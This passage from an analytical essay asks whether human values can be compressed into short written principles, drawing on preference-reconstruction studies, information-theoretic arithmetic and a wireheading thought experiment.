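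They tested this on AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between AI answers, using 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. They repeated the test with every choice reversed. They also invented a dataset from three arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. For that dataset, they used the same 30 pairs to find and test the principles.

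| Choices to reproduce | Language model | With no principles | With five principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's choices | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Invented tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The five principles made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting the real choices. It could already predict roughly which answers people prefer, and the principles may have led it to give less weight to subtler considerations. So the 68.5 per cent can't measure how much information about human preferences the principles contain.

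The principles helped a great deal with the reversed choices, but a shorter instruction might have worked better, since taking the opposite of GPT-4o's unaided choices would have reproduced about 72 per cent of the reversed ones. Only the invented tastes clearly required information that the model lacked. The five principles worked well there, although recovering three simple rules is much easier than summarising what people care about.

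Findeis and colleagues describe their lists as a "lossy" compression and note that quite different lists may fit the same choices equally well. A principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. Some of the lists included principles for choosing wordy or redundant answers, though the people who made the choices were probably not looking for redundancy.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, allowed 30 principles and used three datasets: AlpacaEval, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and PRISM, a collection of conversations on social and ethical topics. On average across six sets of language models, the principles reproduced about 65 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

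They also tried replacing the language model's overall judgement with a simple vote, in which each principle counted once for the answer it favoured. The vote and the language model agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs, so the same 30 principles can give quite different results depending on how they are combined. Carefully rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78 per cent.

The principles didn't have a fixed meaning either. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. When one model read the same principle twice, it agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time. So some of the disagreement between models comes from each model's own inconsistency, and some comes from models reading the words differently.

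Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found their features statistically, then asked a language model to describe them. They used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with about four relevant to a typical pair, and left out questions with objectively correct answers. The features had an average prediction score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On average, the features captured 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an abstract about a very similar method, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal in six datasets.

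Preferences for these features varied widely. Reddit users liked flippant jokes, while raters in some other datasets disliked them. Within one dataset, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A short summary of one group's choices may therefore need many exceptions to fit everyone.

### How much a 65 per cent rule saves

A rule that correctly predicts 65 per cent of choices between two options compresses the record of those choices by only about 7 per cent. Recording 1,000 such choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice. With a rule that gets 650 of them right, you still have to record which 350 it gets wrong. Identifying those 350 among all the possible sets of exceptions takes about 930 bits, so the rule saves only about 70.

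Thirty principles of ten words each would take up perhaps 2,000 bits even with very good compression. At that rate, they would save more bits than they take up only after nearly 30,000 choices. A rule that also gave a probability for each prediction could save more, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time would save over half the original length.

Some of what a rule misses is noise rather than a sign of complicated values. If people decided a fifth of their choices by tossing a coin, a perfect description of their values would still predict only 90 per cent of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually across people, with no separate group of careless raters that researchers could remove.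 The missing 35 per cent is therefore a mixture, in unknown proportions, of real concerns that the principles left out, differences between people, and noise.

### Short for whom

The principles that language models follow can be short because they rely on what the model has already learned, just as "make it the way your grandmother did" is a complete recipe only for a cook who knows how she made it. A rule such as "choose the more helpful answer" works because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text what people find helpful.

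Kolmogorov complexity has a version for informed readers. Let *K*(values | reader) be the length of the shortest program that produces a description of human values when it can use everything the reader knows for free. Then

*K*(values) ≤ *K*(reader) + *K*(values | reader) + a small constant.

The studies of written principles try to make the second term on the right small. That does not give the left side a low upper bound, because the first term may be huge. Even a small model like Gemma-2B takes up about 4 gigabytes. The 100 components and their weights are tiny in comparison, but they cannot be used without the model.

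The size of the reader doesn't show that human values are complicated either. Most of those gigabytes may store grammar, geography and other information that has little to do with human values. The relevant part might be small, but none of these studies tried to extract it.

A stronger model would probably reproduce more choices from the same 30 principles. That would be useful to developers, but the improvement would come from the model and wouldn't show that the principles contained more of human values.

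### Why the wire is a hard case

Suppose a travel agent records 1,000 choices between pairs of holidays. In 980 of them, the more pleasant holiday also offers more time with friends. The customers care most about their friends and always choose the holiday that gives them more time together. The rule "people choose the more pleasant holiday" is therefore right 98 per cent of the time, and the 20 exceptions look like noise. The agent then offers a hotel room with a wire that gives more pleasure than any holiday, but guests must stay there alone. The rule predicts that everyone will take the room, but everyone refuses because they would have no time with their friends.

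Another million choices of the same kind would not help much, because the rule would still be right 98 per cent of the time. The agent needs choices in which pleasure and friendship favour different options. Something similar may be true of real people. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the rule that people choose what they expect to make them happier was right 83 per cent of the time, and the evidence against psychological hedonism came from the other 17 per cent.

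Movva and colleagues call a preference "measurable" if the options in a dataset differ on the feature it concerns. If the two answers in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the choices can't show which values people prefer. By the same reasoning, these datasets can't show whether people would accept wireheading, because the people comparing AI answers weren't choosing between a life with the wire and a life without it.

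Even a measurable preference may not apply elsewhere. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, people were 34 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it emphasised environmental sustainability. The researchers looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the result is weak evidence that people dislike protecting the environment. The feature correctly predicted what people chose, but a powerful system that treated the apparent dislike as a goal could do real damage.

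The components and principles also describe what people want from a chatbot, a film or an answer to a dilemma. People may like numbered lists only because they are easy to read, so the number of features does not measure the number of terminal values.

### What would count as real compression

The most convincing result would be a program that predicted what people want in unfamiliar situations and was only a few pages long, including whatever interprets its principles. Even a program of a few megabytes would be remarkable, because it would be far smaller than the human genome.

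If a large language model has to interpret the principles, they should at least improve its decisions, as they did for the invented tastes. Different models should also reach nearly the same decisions from the same text. If they don't, the text leaves out part of the rule, and each model fills the gap differently.

The test would also have to include choices that separate things that usually go together, such as pleasure without friends or achievement without freedom. Researchers would need to keep discussions of those cases out of the model's training data, or the model could simply repeat the published results. A good test would be whether the model could predict that about half of people would take a daily pleasure pill, while far fewer would enter the experience machine.

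Even that would compress people's answers, including their mistakes. A program might correctly predict how many students would stay in De Brigard's machine by modelling status quo bias. Before it could serve as a description of what people value, someone would have to decide which predictions reflected values and which reflected bias. If they used their own judgement to decide, the description would be incomplete without that judgement.
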